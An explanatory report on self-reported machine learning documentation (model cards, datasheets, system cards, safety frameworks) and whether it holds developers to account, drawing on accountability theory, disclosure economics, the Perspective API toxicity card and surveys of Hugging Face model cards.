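# Self-reported documentation as an accountability mechanism for machine learning developers

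## What self-written documentation is, and how it could hold a developer to account

Self-reported documentation is a machine learning developer's written account of its own model or dataset, covering what it is for, how it was built, how it performed in tests and where it fails. "Self-reported" means that no outside party confirmed the content. Academic researchers, start-ups and the largest AI companies publish such documents. Policymakers rely on them because a developer knows far more about its model than the people who buy it, regulate it or are affected by its decisions.

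Such a document can be informative without holding the developer to account, since a company can publish fifty accurate pages and still not have to answer to anyone.

### The documents

A datasheet accompanies a dataset and records how the dataset was made, what it contains and what it is suited for. The people who collected and cleaned the data write it, ideally while they work. A model card sets out a trained model's intended uses, test results and known limits, in a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. The team that trained the model writes it, normally at release.

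A system card is longer and usually comes from a large AI company, which publishes it when launching a model or product to describe the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The word "system" matters because a commercial chatbot consists of a model plus filters, other firms' software and an interface. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) observe in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that these parts can behave differently once a company has combined them. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a system card that developers would keep updating after launch as they find and fix hazards.

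A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company adopts it ahead of any particular model and revises it from time to time. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites three early examples, all from 2023: Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's preparedness framework and Google DeepMind's scaling policy. A safety report applies the framework to one model and gives the results. The company's staff write it around the time of release, either as part of the system card or as a separate document.

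A company's documentation seldom has a single author. Winecoff and Bogen describe engineers and data scientists who supply the technical detail, compliance staff who check it against company policy and the law, and executives who may use it to decide whether to launch. They also distinguish documentation from transparency. A company can keep thorough internal records but publish little of them, and what it publishes may omit the most important details. Nobody can work out from a finished model who labelled the training data or which ethics reviews took place, so if staff did not record this at the time, the information may be lost.

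### What accountability requires

Documentation helps only if it lets somebody act, because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, it does not reduce risk directly. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written about the institutions of the European Union, the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, here whoever would act on the documentation, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

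The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for instance, often exposes a failure and leaves the remedy to parliament. But Bovens insists that some sanction be possible. Without it, he argues, there is only the "non-committal provision of information". He also excludes from accountability any information that an actor gives to the public at large, and any account that the actor was free to withhold.

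An ordinary model card lacks most of what this definition requires. There is an actor and some explanation, but a developer who publishes voluntarily is not obliged to explain anything, addresses whoever downloads the file, and need not reply to questions. No reader has the authority to rule that the card is inadequate, and no set consequence follows if it is. A published document therefore provides only the first stage of accountability, and the questioning, judgement and consequences must come from elsewhere.

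Voluntary documents can still provide some accountability. Bovens allows for informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, and he counts journalists among the possible forums. A company that publishes a system card, takes hostile questions from reporters and corrects its errors has gone some way beyond one-way disclosure, though it can stop whenever it likes.

Safety frameworks also raise the problem of who sets the standard of judgement. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a critique of current AI safety practice, objects that the developer selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then decides that its own mitigations are sufficient. Which risks are tolerable is a question for society, but here the developer answers it, even though its own conduct is being judged. In Bovens's terms, the actor has taken over the forum's role. A safety report written under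 such a framework can be entirely honest about whether the model crossed the company's threshold without establishing whether that threshold was appropriate.

Governments follow the same pattern when they describe their own systems. In November 2025 Canada published a register of AI in the federal public service, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. They found plenty of technical description but very little about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty required of the staff who run the systems. They called this "visibility without contestability", because citizens could see that a system existed but could not use the register to dispute what it did.

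### Routes from a document to a consequence

If the document is only the opening stage, there are four plausible ways to supply the rest, and they depend on quite different people.

The most familiar way for documentation to hold a developer to account is through the market. Buyers read the model cards and choose the better models, so developers of worse ones lose business. The buyers are the forum, and their sanction is to go elsewhere. Evidence from other industries is somewhat encouraging. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that when authorities made restaurants' hygiene grades prominent, kitchens improved and diners moved towards the cleaner ones. Public report cards for health care also changed patients' choices, but they led to risk selection, in which providers favour patients who will make their figures look good. A developer can similarly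 favour benchmarks on which its model does well. The comparison with restaurants is also limited because inspectors assign hygiene grades, whereas developers write their own model cards.

A card gives auditors dated, specific claims to check. An outsider can rerun a test and compare results if the card gives the test's name, a version number and a score, but can't check a claim as vague as "We evaluated the model for bias." Winecoff and Bogen accordingly treat documentation as an input to internal and third-party audits. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to change their behaviour before any check takes place, because less cautious developers would have a reason to spend more on safety if domain experts could verify their claims.

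Written statements are useful to regulators, who can enforce them against the companies that made them. To show that a company was careless, a regulator must first establish what care required, which is hard in a field where experts disagree. If the company has promised in writing to run a certain test before release, the regulator only has to show that it did not run the test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, builds on such statements. Documentation also helps governments identify what to regulate. Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

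The last route to accountability does not depend on anyone reading the documentation. A team that has to fill in a section on known limits may look for some, and may change the model because of what it finds. Winecoff and Bogen analysed 37 documentation frameworks and found that this was a common aim, along with informing others, easing collaboration and supporting good practice. Only eight of the frameworks came with any evidence of how they worked in practice. That evidence and 14 further studies showed that practitioners lacked time and incentives, were cut off from colleagues who held the information, were sometimes unable to act on ethical concerns, and worked with forms that did not fit their daily routine. Under such conditions, a team may simply fill in the boxes, which is known as ritual compliance.

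### Why silence might reveal bad news

All four routes seem to share a weakness, since a developer with something to hide can publish nothing. But in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sceptical buyers will force nearly all sellers to disclose what they know if disclosure costs nothing, claims are verifiable and everyone knows that the sellers have the information. Economists call this process unraveling.

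In a simple example, five developers have models of quality 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Buyers cannot see a model's quality. They pay what a model is worth if its developer discloses its quality, and they value every other model at the average of the undisclosed ones. At the start, nobody has published anything, and the developer with the most to gain from disclosing moves first.

| Developers still silent | What buyers pay a silent developer | Who breaks the silence |
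|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 90, gaining 40 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 | 70, gaining 30 |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50, gaining 20 |
| 10, 30 | 20 | 30, gaining 10 |
| 10 | 10 | nobody |

Each departure lowers the average for those who remain, which gives the best of them a reason to leave too. The developer at 30 would have preferred to stay in the original pool, where it earned 50. Once the pool has shrunk to two, it earns only 20 by staying silent, so it publishes. The developer at 10 is left alone, and buyers can infer from its silence exactly what they would have learned from a card. If the market works this way, there is little need to force developers to write documentation.

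Now suppose disclosure costs 15, for running the tests and writing them up. The developers at 90, 70 and 50 still publish in turn, because they keep 75, 55 and 35, while silence would have earned them 50, 40 and 30. The developer at 30 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 15, while silence alongside the developer at 10 earns it 20. The process stops there, and buyers cannot tell the mediocre developer from the bad one. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the general result that a cost of disclosure leads everyone below some threshold to withhold.

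The process can also settle on full disclosure. Suppose buyers already take silence to mean a quality of 10. The developer at 30 then gets 10 by staying quiet and 15 by paying to disclose, so it discloses, and the buyers' assumption turns out to be correct. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure is certain to fail only if the cost would leave some developer worse off than being taken for the worst, which in this example requires a cost above 20. Costs and qualities are the same in both outcomes, and only buyers' expectations lead to the different results, so a settled custom that every serious developer publishes a card can help sustain disclosure without any law behind it.

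Reporting may also be hardest on the most advanced developers. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders patch their software, but it also hints to a competitor that the laboratory may be ahead, and the competitor may start its next training run sooner. The laboratory warns only if the benefit exceeds the reporting cost plus the loss it expects from the competitor's response. If the benefit is 10 and the competitor is certain to speed up, a laboratory with a small lead, which would lose 4, reports only if its reporting cost is below 6. A laboratory with a more valuable lead, which would lose 8, reports only if that cost is below 2. In this model, more advanced laboratories are less likely to warn, which is the reverse of the pattern in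 the table above.

Ding has in mind Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Ding acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule, so the size of this drawback is unknown. In Ding's model, however, if preventing a shared accident is all that a laboratory gains from warning, the warnings it chooses to give lower the overall risk of an accident, even after accounting for the rival's acceleration.

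Silence can also mean that a developer has nothing to disclose. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each level of quality, and only one of each pair has tested its model. The five untested developers have no result to publish, and their average quality is 50. If the tested developers at 10 and 30 also stay silent, the seven silent developers average about 41, more than either of the two would get by disclosing. Both can hide their low scores as long as buyers cannot tell a bad result from no result. A duty to run the test would prevent this, even if developers had to publish only the fact that they had run it.

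Everything above assumes that buyers notice when a developer publishes nothing and think about why. Suppose instead that they keep paying 50 for any model they have heard nothing about. The developers at 70 and 90 publish. The developers at 10 and 30 publish nothing and receive 50 each, while the one at 50 gains nothing either way. A buyer who ends up with the worst model has overpaid by 40.

Real people fall somewhere in between. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a simple laboratory game. A sender held private information and could reveal it or keep quiet, and a receiver had to act in response. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender kept quiet. Senders seem to have known this, because how much they withheld closely matched what they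 said they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

The receivers were credulous when they did not get repeated feedback. A firm that switches between AI models every week may learn from repeated feedback what a missing test result tends to mean, but a hospital that buys one diagnostic system in five years probably will not. The people whose scans the system analyzes did not choose it.

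The last assumption, verification, matters most. The argument requires that a developer who discloses 70 really is a 70. If nobody can check, the developer at 10 can just as easily print 90 on its card, and so can everyone else. Buyers then learn nothing from five cards that all claim 90, and they go back to paying the average of 50. The honest developer at 90 loses 40 and cannot distinguish itself from the rest. Silence no longer reveals bad news, because nobody has a reason to be silent. Grossman and Milgrom's result applies to sellers who can withhold the truth but cannot lie, so it does not cover self-reported documentation that nobody can check.

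Outsiders can usually verify only part of what a developer reports. Someone with access to a model can often rerun a public benchmark, but cannot see what was in the training data or which tests the developer ran and then dropped. A card can therefore mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. Erlei and colleagues argue that providers have an incentive for this selective disclosure, because they gain by showing what is favourable, hiding what is not, and sometimes using complexity to obscure the difference.

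Defenders of model cards accept the point. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) calls it a general challenge of governing by information, and proposes linking the card to the model's use policy and licence, so that an omission in one would be inconsistent with the others. It also proposes third-party audits, checks by model-hosting platforms, and community-run benchmarks. The audits and outside tests look like the stronger part of the proposal, because comparing a developer's three documents can expose inconsistencies, but a careful enough developer will avoid them.

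### Whether seeing is knowing

In *Seeing without knowing*, an article on algorithmic accountability first published in 2016, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that even complete and truthful disclosure would not be enough to hold a developer to account. They dispute the reasoning that observers who can see inside a system will understand it and can therefore govern it, and they list ten ways this reasoning fails. For example, disclosure changes nothing if the people it exposes are too powerful to shame. They cite data brokers, firms that trade in personal information, as an industry that has so far outlasted calls for openness. A company can also disclose so much that the important information is hard to find. Openness shifts the work of finding and interpreting the information onto individuals.

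Ananny and Crawford's deeper objection is that an algorithmic system includes the people and institutions around the software, so much of its effect can't be seen by examining the software alone. Readers of a model card for a program that ranks job applicants may learn its precise error rates, but they cannot learn from the card whether recruiters ever look past the first ten names.

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, agree that an organisation could release all its documentation, procedures and code and still not be transparent if the relevant audience does not understand them. They conclude that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience, one with the interest and ability to question what it reads. On this view, disclosure fails partly because it lacks such readers, a problem that is easier to fix than any inherent limit on what people can learn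 from disclosure.

According to Kolt and colleagues, a government body acting as such a reader needs enough security to protect sensitive information, the technical skill to draw conclusions from it, the legal authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to act impartially. Under their scheme, officials who receive a developer's report can consult their own specialists, ask the developer for more information, and request or run further safety tests. This restores the power to question the developer, which brings the arrangement close to Bovens's forum. Kolt and colleagues admit that governments would have to build much of this capacity, and that doing so would take considerable time and talent.

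There is also experimental evidence that readers can make good use of incomplete information. Erlei and colleagues recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones about 15 per cent. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw accuracy labels that were true but incomplete, since all the good systems and a third of the bad ones had high scores.

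The label raised earnings, but by less when more of the systems were bad. Each correct answer earned 30 coins. When three systems in ten were bad, the label added about 36 coins per ten decisions, or a little over one extra correct answer. The gain fell to about 24 coins when six in ten were bad, and to 8 coins when nine in ten were bad, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the decline occurs because a high score becomes less reliable as bad systems become more common. With three bad systems in ten, seven of the eight systems with high scores are good. With nine bad systems, only one of the four with high scores is good, so a reader who trusts a high score will usually be wrong.

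Fuller disclosure helped even more. When Erlei and colleagues gave one group full information in the market where nine systems in ten were bad, earnings rose by about 91 coins per ten decisions. Yet these participants handed over only 58 per cent of their decisions to a system, although they could identify with certainty one that was right nine times in ten.

The participants were ordinary members of the public, but they had completed a tutorial and had to answer every comprehension question correctly before starting, so they were better prepared than most people who open a model card. They also had true labels, written by the researchers who had built the systems, which is an advantage that preparation can't give the reader of a developer's own card.

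## The model card proposal of 2019

Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, presented the model card at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) complained that systematic errors in commercial models had been discovered only after companies deployed them and people reported the harm. They gave the example of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation for trained models, where it existed, gave buyers very little information about such problems.

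### One or two pages, nine sections

The proposed card runs to one or two pages. It opens with model details, such as who built the model, when, the version and where to send questions. The next section describes the model's intended uses and lists unsuitable ones. The "factors" section covers the groups of people, instruments and environments that might affect performance, such as skin type, camera or lighting. Sections on metrics, evaluation data and training data explain how the developer tested and built the model, and the quantitative analyses give the test results. The card ends with ethical considerations, then caveats and recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues left the format flexible and did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

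"Model Cards for Model Reporting" called for developers to report results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. The idea of combining groups came from Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on a failed lawsuit of 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so the hiring figures for women and for Black people could both look good even if Black women could not get hired.

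Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the model reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Among men as a whole, the more noticeable problem was that the model missed many real smiles.

They expected seven kinds of reader, each with a different use for the card.

| Reader | What the reader would do with the card |
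|---|---|
| Machine learning practitioners | Judge whether the model suits the intended use and follow its performance over time |
| Developers of other models | Compare results and make decisions about training their own |
| Software developers | Design products around the model's predictions |
| Policymakers | Understand how a system may fail or succeed in ways that affect people |
| Organisations | Decide whether to adopt the technology |
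| People with some knowledge of machine learning | Consider fine-tuning, combining models or adding rules |
| People affected by a model | Understand how it works, or use the card to pursue remedies |

The goal in the last row is the hardest for a two-page document to meet. Someone treated unfairly because of a model would first have to learn which model it was, then find and understand its card. The card would give them an address for questions but no right to an answer.

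### The card for a toxicity classifier

The second sample card described Perspective API, a free and already widely used service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The service scores text from 0 to 1 according to how likely readers are to find it toxic. Jigsaw defined "toxic" as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to drive people out of a discussion. According to the card, the classifier was intended for helping human moderators and giving feedback to people writing comments, not for fully automated moderation or judging particular individuals.

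Version 1 often misclassified mentions of a group as attacks on it. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that early classifiers gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. In their training data, the word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of comments overall, so the model learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. According to an Engadget report archived in the AI Incident Database, Perspective rated "I am a gay black woman" as 87 per cent toxic, while "I am a man" was among the least toxic phrases.

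To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues inserted about 50 identity terms into template sentences, some harmless ("I am ...") and some abusive ("I hate all ..."). This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. A common score for classifiers is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

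Ordinary AUC can miss this sort of bias. If a classifier adds 0.3 to the score of every comment containing "gay", the toxic comments in that group still outrank the harmless ones, so the group's AUC doesn't change. But in a mixed set of comments, a harmless remark about being gay may outrank a real insult. Dixon and colleagues therefore calculated a "pinned" AUC on a set in which half the comments contained the term and the other half were drawn from the whole collection. In their simulated example, three groups had an ordinary AUC of 0.93, but the pinned AUC was 0.79 for the group with inflated scores and 0.84 for the other two.

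Mitchell and colleagues used a version of this test set that also combined identity terms. Their card showed that version 1 performed poorly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and that version 5 performed much more evenly. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) published comparable figures for versions 1 and 6 on the original test set in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*. The pinned AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.98 for "homosexual", from 0.87 to 0.96 for "gay" and from 0.91 to 0.99 for "lesbian". For "heterosexual", it was already 0.98 in version 1.

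The improvement came largely from better-balanced training data. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to 127,820 labelled comments, choosing passages that contained the terms most associated with abuse. Performance on the identity sentences improved, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

Mitchell and colleagues suggested that if companies routinely launched such services with a model card, their teams might catch some of these biases earlier. That is plausible, because template sentences take little effort to write. But Jigsaw had already looked for bias. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the model did well on its test data, and the team also audited the labels that human raters had given the training comments. Users still found the false positives. A card prompts a team to list the foreseeable factors that might affect performance,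 which helps only if someone thinks of the right ones.

### What an outsider could check

The test results were the easiest part of the toxicity card to check, because the template sentences were open source and Jigsaw offered the classifier to the public. An outsider could run the same sentences through the classifier and compare scores.

Pinned AUC could mislead, however. When Borkan and colleagues deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the test set, Version 1's pinned AUC for the term rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model was as biased as before. A developer could make a model look fairer this way without reporting any false numbers. The flaw did not undermine results on the original test set, because that set was balanced. Five of the six people who published the problem had also devised the metric, which counts in favour of self-reporting.

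Readers of the card could not check the training data, which it described as proprietary. It disclosed only that the data included comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, labelled by crowdworkers. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed the consequences for researchers who relied on Perspective API, and described biases in it as "measurable but not explicable". Outsiders could show, for instance, that it overrated the toxicity of African-American English, but could not tell whether the cause lay in the choice of raters, their instructions or the comments they saw.

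Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity, which the model card repeated, required a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the instructions for raters let them label a comment toxic if it met either condition. Jigsaw's documentation also did not mention that the system scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which matters to anyone using it on long comments.

Even the results that outsiders could check applied only to a particular version of the model. Mitchell and colleagues recognised this and wanted a new card with every release, but Jigsaw later retrained the model without announcing every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a collection of about 100,000 prompts that researchers had first scored by September 2020. The number that Perspective rated toxic had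 fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. When they rescored the text behind HELM, a public benchmark that covered 37 language models, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd although its text was the same. A reader with an accurate card for an old version would have had no warning of these changes in scoring.

Nobody will be able to repeat the tests after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which record how the classifier behaved but can't show how it would score a new sentence.

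Developers can also cite a model card in response to a concern that the card does not address. When Fortune (2019) asked about racial bias in Perspective, a Jigsaw spokesperson pointed to model cards as part of the company's efforts against bias. The published toxicity card reported results for words that name a group, but not for the way members of a group write, so it could not show whether the classifier scored African-American English unfairly.

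Hartmann and colleagues nonetheless credit Jigsaw with openness that is rare among commercial providers. The company published its own failures and ran a public competition on them. They warn against concluding from the amount of criticism that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect.

### What the authors wanted alongside the card

Mitchell and colleagues did not present the card as sufficient. They conceded that its usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or accidental. They also wanted third-party audits of algorithms, adversarial testing (trying to make a system fail) by analysts with and without technical training, and better ways for users to report problems. The history of Perspective supports the last proposal, since users found the fault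 that the sample card later documented.

### Datasheets, FactSheets and internal audits

Other researchers were working on similar documents at the time. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) wrote *Datasheets for Datasets* mainly for people who make or use datasets. Makers were to read the datasheet questions before collecting any data and answer them as they worked, so that they could still change course. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the answers because answering the questions was meant to make people think.

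Gebru and colleagues borrowed the name "datasheet" from electronics, where a datasheet gives a component's operating characteristics and test results. International standards specify how manufacturers should test such components. No such standards exist for dataset datasheets, so readers must rely on the word of the people who write them. Gebru and colleagues stated that a datasheet was not meant as "verification or proof" of what the dataset contained.

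Gebru and colleagues spread the legal and ethical questions across other sections of the datasheet because product teams at two large technology companies tended to skip them when they appeared together. After advice from outside lawyers, they stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead. They acknowledged that a datasheet could expose an organisation to legal risk. This risk gives the most candid organisations a reason to disclose less.

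*FactSheets*, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018), addressed the customers of AI services, who are often software developers with less machine learning expertise than the supplier. It modelled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a manufacturer's written assurance that its product meets a standard. The manufacturer usually runs the tests itself. American law accepts the manufacturer's own tests for many consumer products but requires an approved laboratory to test children's products.

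Arnold and colleagues saw that suppliers would choose flattering tests if they could, so they wanted common standards to set the metrics and testing conditions. They argued that precise enough specifications would let customers reproduce the results and spare the industry the burden of third-party testing. Suppliers would be able to add test results to a FactSheet but not remove them, and would issue a new version whenever the service changed. The proposal would have dealt with two of the problems at Perspective, but it depended on standards that did not yet exist.

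In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed a different reader for model cards and datasheets, an audit team inside the company. Five of the nine authors had also worked on the model card paper. In their scheme, auditors establish what a product is for and who is building it, collect the documents, test the system and agree a plan to fix what they find. They can require the product team to supply missing documentation, or can write it themselves. All the documents go into a design history file, modelled on the one American law requires medical device manufacturers to keep, so that somebody investigating a failure can reconstruct who decided what.

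Raji and colleagues favoured internal auditors because outside auditors usually see only a model's outputs, while companies protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. In their hypothetical example of a tool to screen for child abuse, the audit might lead the company to stall or cancel the project. But internal auditors work for the company whose product they are judging. Raji and colleagues admitted that these auditors would find it difficult to be independent and that an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation. They noted that in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audit is only one part of a wider system of checks.

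### What the designs could do if nobody verified them

Buyers learn little from figures in a FactSheet or model card that nobody checks. Standard metrics make it easier for customers to rerun a test, but they offer protection only if a customer does so.

Documentation can benefit a developer's own team whether or not outsiders check it, but datasheets and internal audits do more for the team than model cards. A team answers datasheet questions while it can still collect different data, and an internal auditor can insist on an answer and recommend against a launch. Mitchell and colleagues intended the model card to accompany a model after a review had already found that its benefits outweighed its risks, so the team has less opportunity to act on what it learns from writing one.

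Regulators and courts could make some use of unverified statements, but someone would still have to discover that a statement was false. Arnold and colleagues expected FactSheets to form the basis of service agreements, so a customer might have a contractual claim if a service fell short. The internal audit file would probably be the best evidence of what a company knew before a launch, but it stays inside the company unless the law can compel its release.

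Kolt and colleagues expected the prospect of outside checks to make developers more careful, but outsiders can check only what they can access. Jigsaw's colleagues at Google reported results on a public test set for a classifier that anyone could query, so they would have run a real risk of being caught if they had invented the figures. A developer that invents results on private data, for a model that outsiders cannot use, runs almost no such risk.

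## Nearly half a million model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where anyone can publish a trained model for others to download. The company made the model card a default part of publishing a model. Each model has its own page, which displays the contents of the owner's README.md file under the label "Model card". In *Model Cards*, the company asks developers to describe the model, its intended uses, its limitations and biases, and how they trained it. At the end of 2022, it also released an updated template with headings to fill in.

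Model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to *Building a model card*, part of a Hugging Face online course. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) noted in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that the site also does not check what a card contains. Its cards are therefore a very large record of what developers write about their own models when they fill in a form and nobody checks the answers.

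### What the cards contained in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face as it stood on 1 October 2022, when 32,111 of its 74,970 models had cards. (The paper gives this share as 44.2 per cent, but the counts give 42.8 per cent.) Models with cards were a minority but accounted for 90.5 per cent of all downloads.

Liang and colleagues then searched the cards for keywords that indicate particular sections. They looked separately at the cards of the 100 most downloaded models.

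| Section | All cards with the section (%) | Top 100 cards with the section (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Citation | 14.4 | 67 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

Developers filled in the training section most often. Anyone who has just trained a model knows which data and settings they used, but they have to test the model before they can write about evaluation or limitations, and they may not like the results. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 appear to have come from AutoNLP and AutoTrain, tools that train a model and write part of its card at the same time.

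Even completed sections often lacked the detail that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted. Evaluation results were usually a single score for the whole test set, with no breakdown by group. Among the top 100 cards, 89 per cent of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, typically that the model was "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it gives users no information about what would go wrong in production.

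### Risk sections in July 2024

Less than two years later the site had ten times as many models. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected all 461,181 cards available in July 2024. They searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, misuse, safety and similar subjects, and found that 64,116 cards, or 14 per cent, had at least one.

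Of these risk sections, 96 per cent were exact duplicates, mostly because 52,983 cards still contained the template's request for information about risks instead of an answer. Some other cards only referred readers to a related model's card. Only 9,668 cards, or 2.1 per cent of those on the site, named any risk. Since Rao and colleagues found just 2,672 cards with distinct risk text, roughly 7,000 of the 9,668 must have repeated text from another card.

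Rao and colleagues ran the same search on the 2022 snapshot. They found a risk section in 17 per cent of cards, only slightly more than in 2024, but nearly all of those sections had real content. Between 13 and 16 per cent of cards named a risk (the paper gives two different totals). The updated template plausibly explains the change, because it came out after the 2022 snapshot and would have given many cards a risk heading with nothing written under it. Counting only headings would have missed most of the decline in cards that named a risk.

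### Stated risks and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues also compared the risks that developers named with harms that had already happened. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract risks from the cards and sort them into seven categories. They sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm, in the same way. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 90 per cent of 50 sampled cards when extracting risks, and on 84 per cent of 50 sampled risks when sorting them.

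| Category | Share of risks named by developers (%) | Share of recorded incidents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44 | 27 |
| System failures and limitations | 37 | 24 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 13 |
| Malicious use | 4 | 22 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 8 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2 | 4 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6 | 2 |

Developers were right to worry about bias and technical failure, which together made up half of the incidents. They wrote very little about people using a model to hurt others, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 per cent of incidents. The developer of one text-to-video model listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk in its card but did not explain what anyone should guard against. In one recorded incident, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out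 of thousands of dollars.

The developers' column counts all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including copies, so a few widely copied authors strongly influence its percentages. The incidents come from the news and don't necessarily involve any of the models whose cards Rao and colleagues read. The comparison suggests what developers as a group tend to overlook, but it can't show that a particular card was wrong.

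The catalogue also contains some of the best evidence for self-reporting. Some developers warned that their model struggled with texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with compressed images, or with recognising fear in a face. An outsider might need weeks of testing to discover a limitation that the developer could describe in a sentence. Rao and colleagues found much less of this kind of detail in the academic literature on AI risk and in the incident reports.

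### Is this ritual compliance?

Fifty thousand untouched templates look like ritual compliance, in which the document exists but the work behind it may not. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Following those structures strictly would often interfere with the work, so organisations detach them from what their staff actually do. They also discourage close inspection, which would expose the gap.

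Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) described how auditing spread in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors often examined an organisation's systems for checking itself more closely than the quality of its work. Organisations learned to produce records that auditors could examine. An audit might then reassure the public without changing anything, or distort the work by drawing effort towards whatever was easiest to audit.

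Hugging Face provides a template for model cards but has nobody to inspect them, so Meyer and Rowan's account fits it better than Power's. The fit is still loose, because the organisations Meyer and Rowan describe keep up appearances, whereas a developer who publishes a visibly blank section is hardly pretending to have filled it in. Software also produced some of the cards without anyone deciding what to include.

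Cards that look finished are better candidates for ritual compliance. Bhat and colleagues audited 132 pieces of documentation: 50 Hugging Face cards, 24 cards from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub pages that did not claim to be model cards. They asked 22 yes-or-no questions about each, based on the original proposal. About 35 per cent of the documents discussed bias or ethics, but fewer than 10 per cent described a process for dealing with ethical problems, and fewer than 10 per cent gave any measurements. One company said it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of its model, without discussing it further. Omitting such data does not prevent bias, because other information about a person can reveal the same things. The company may have done more work than it reported, but readers cannot tell from the card.

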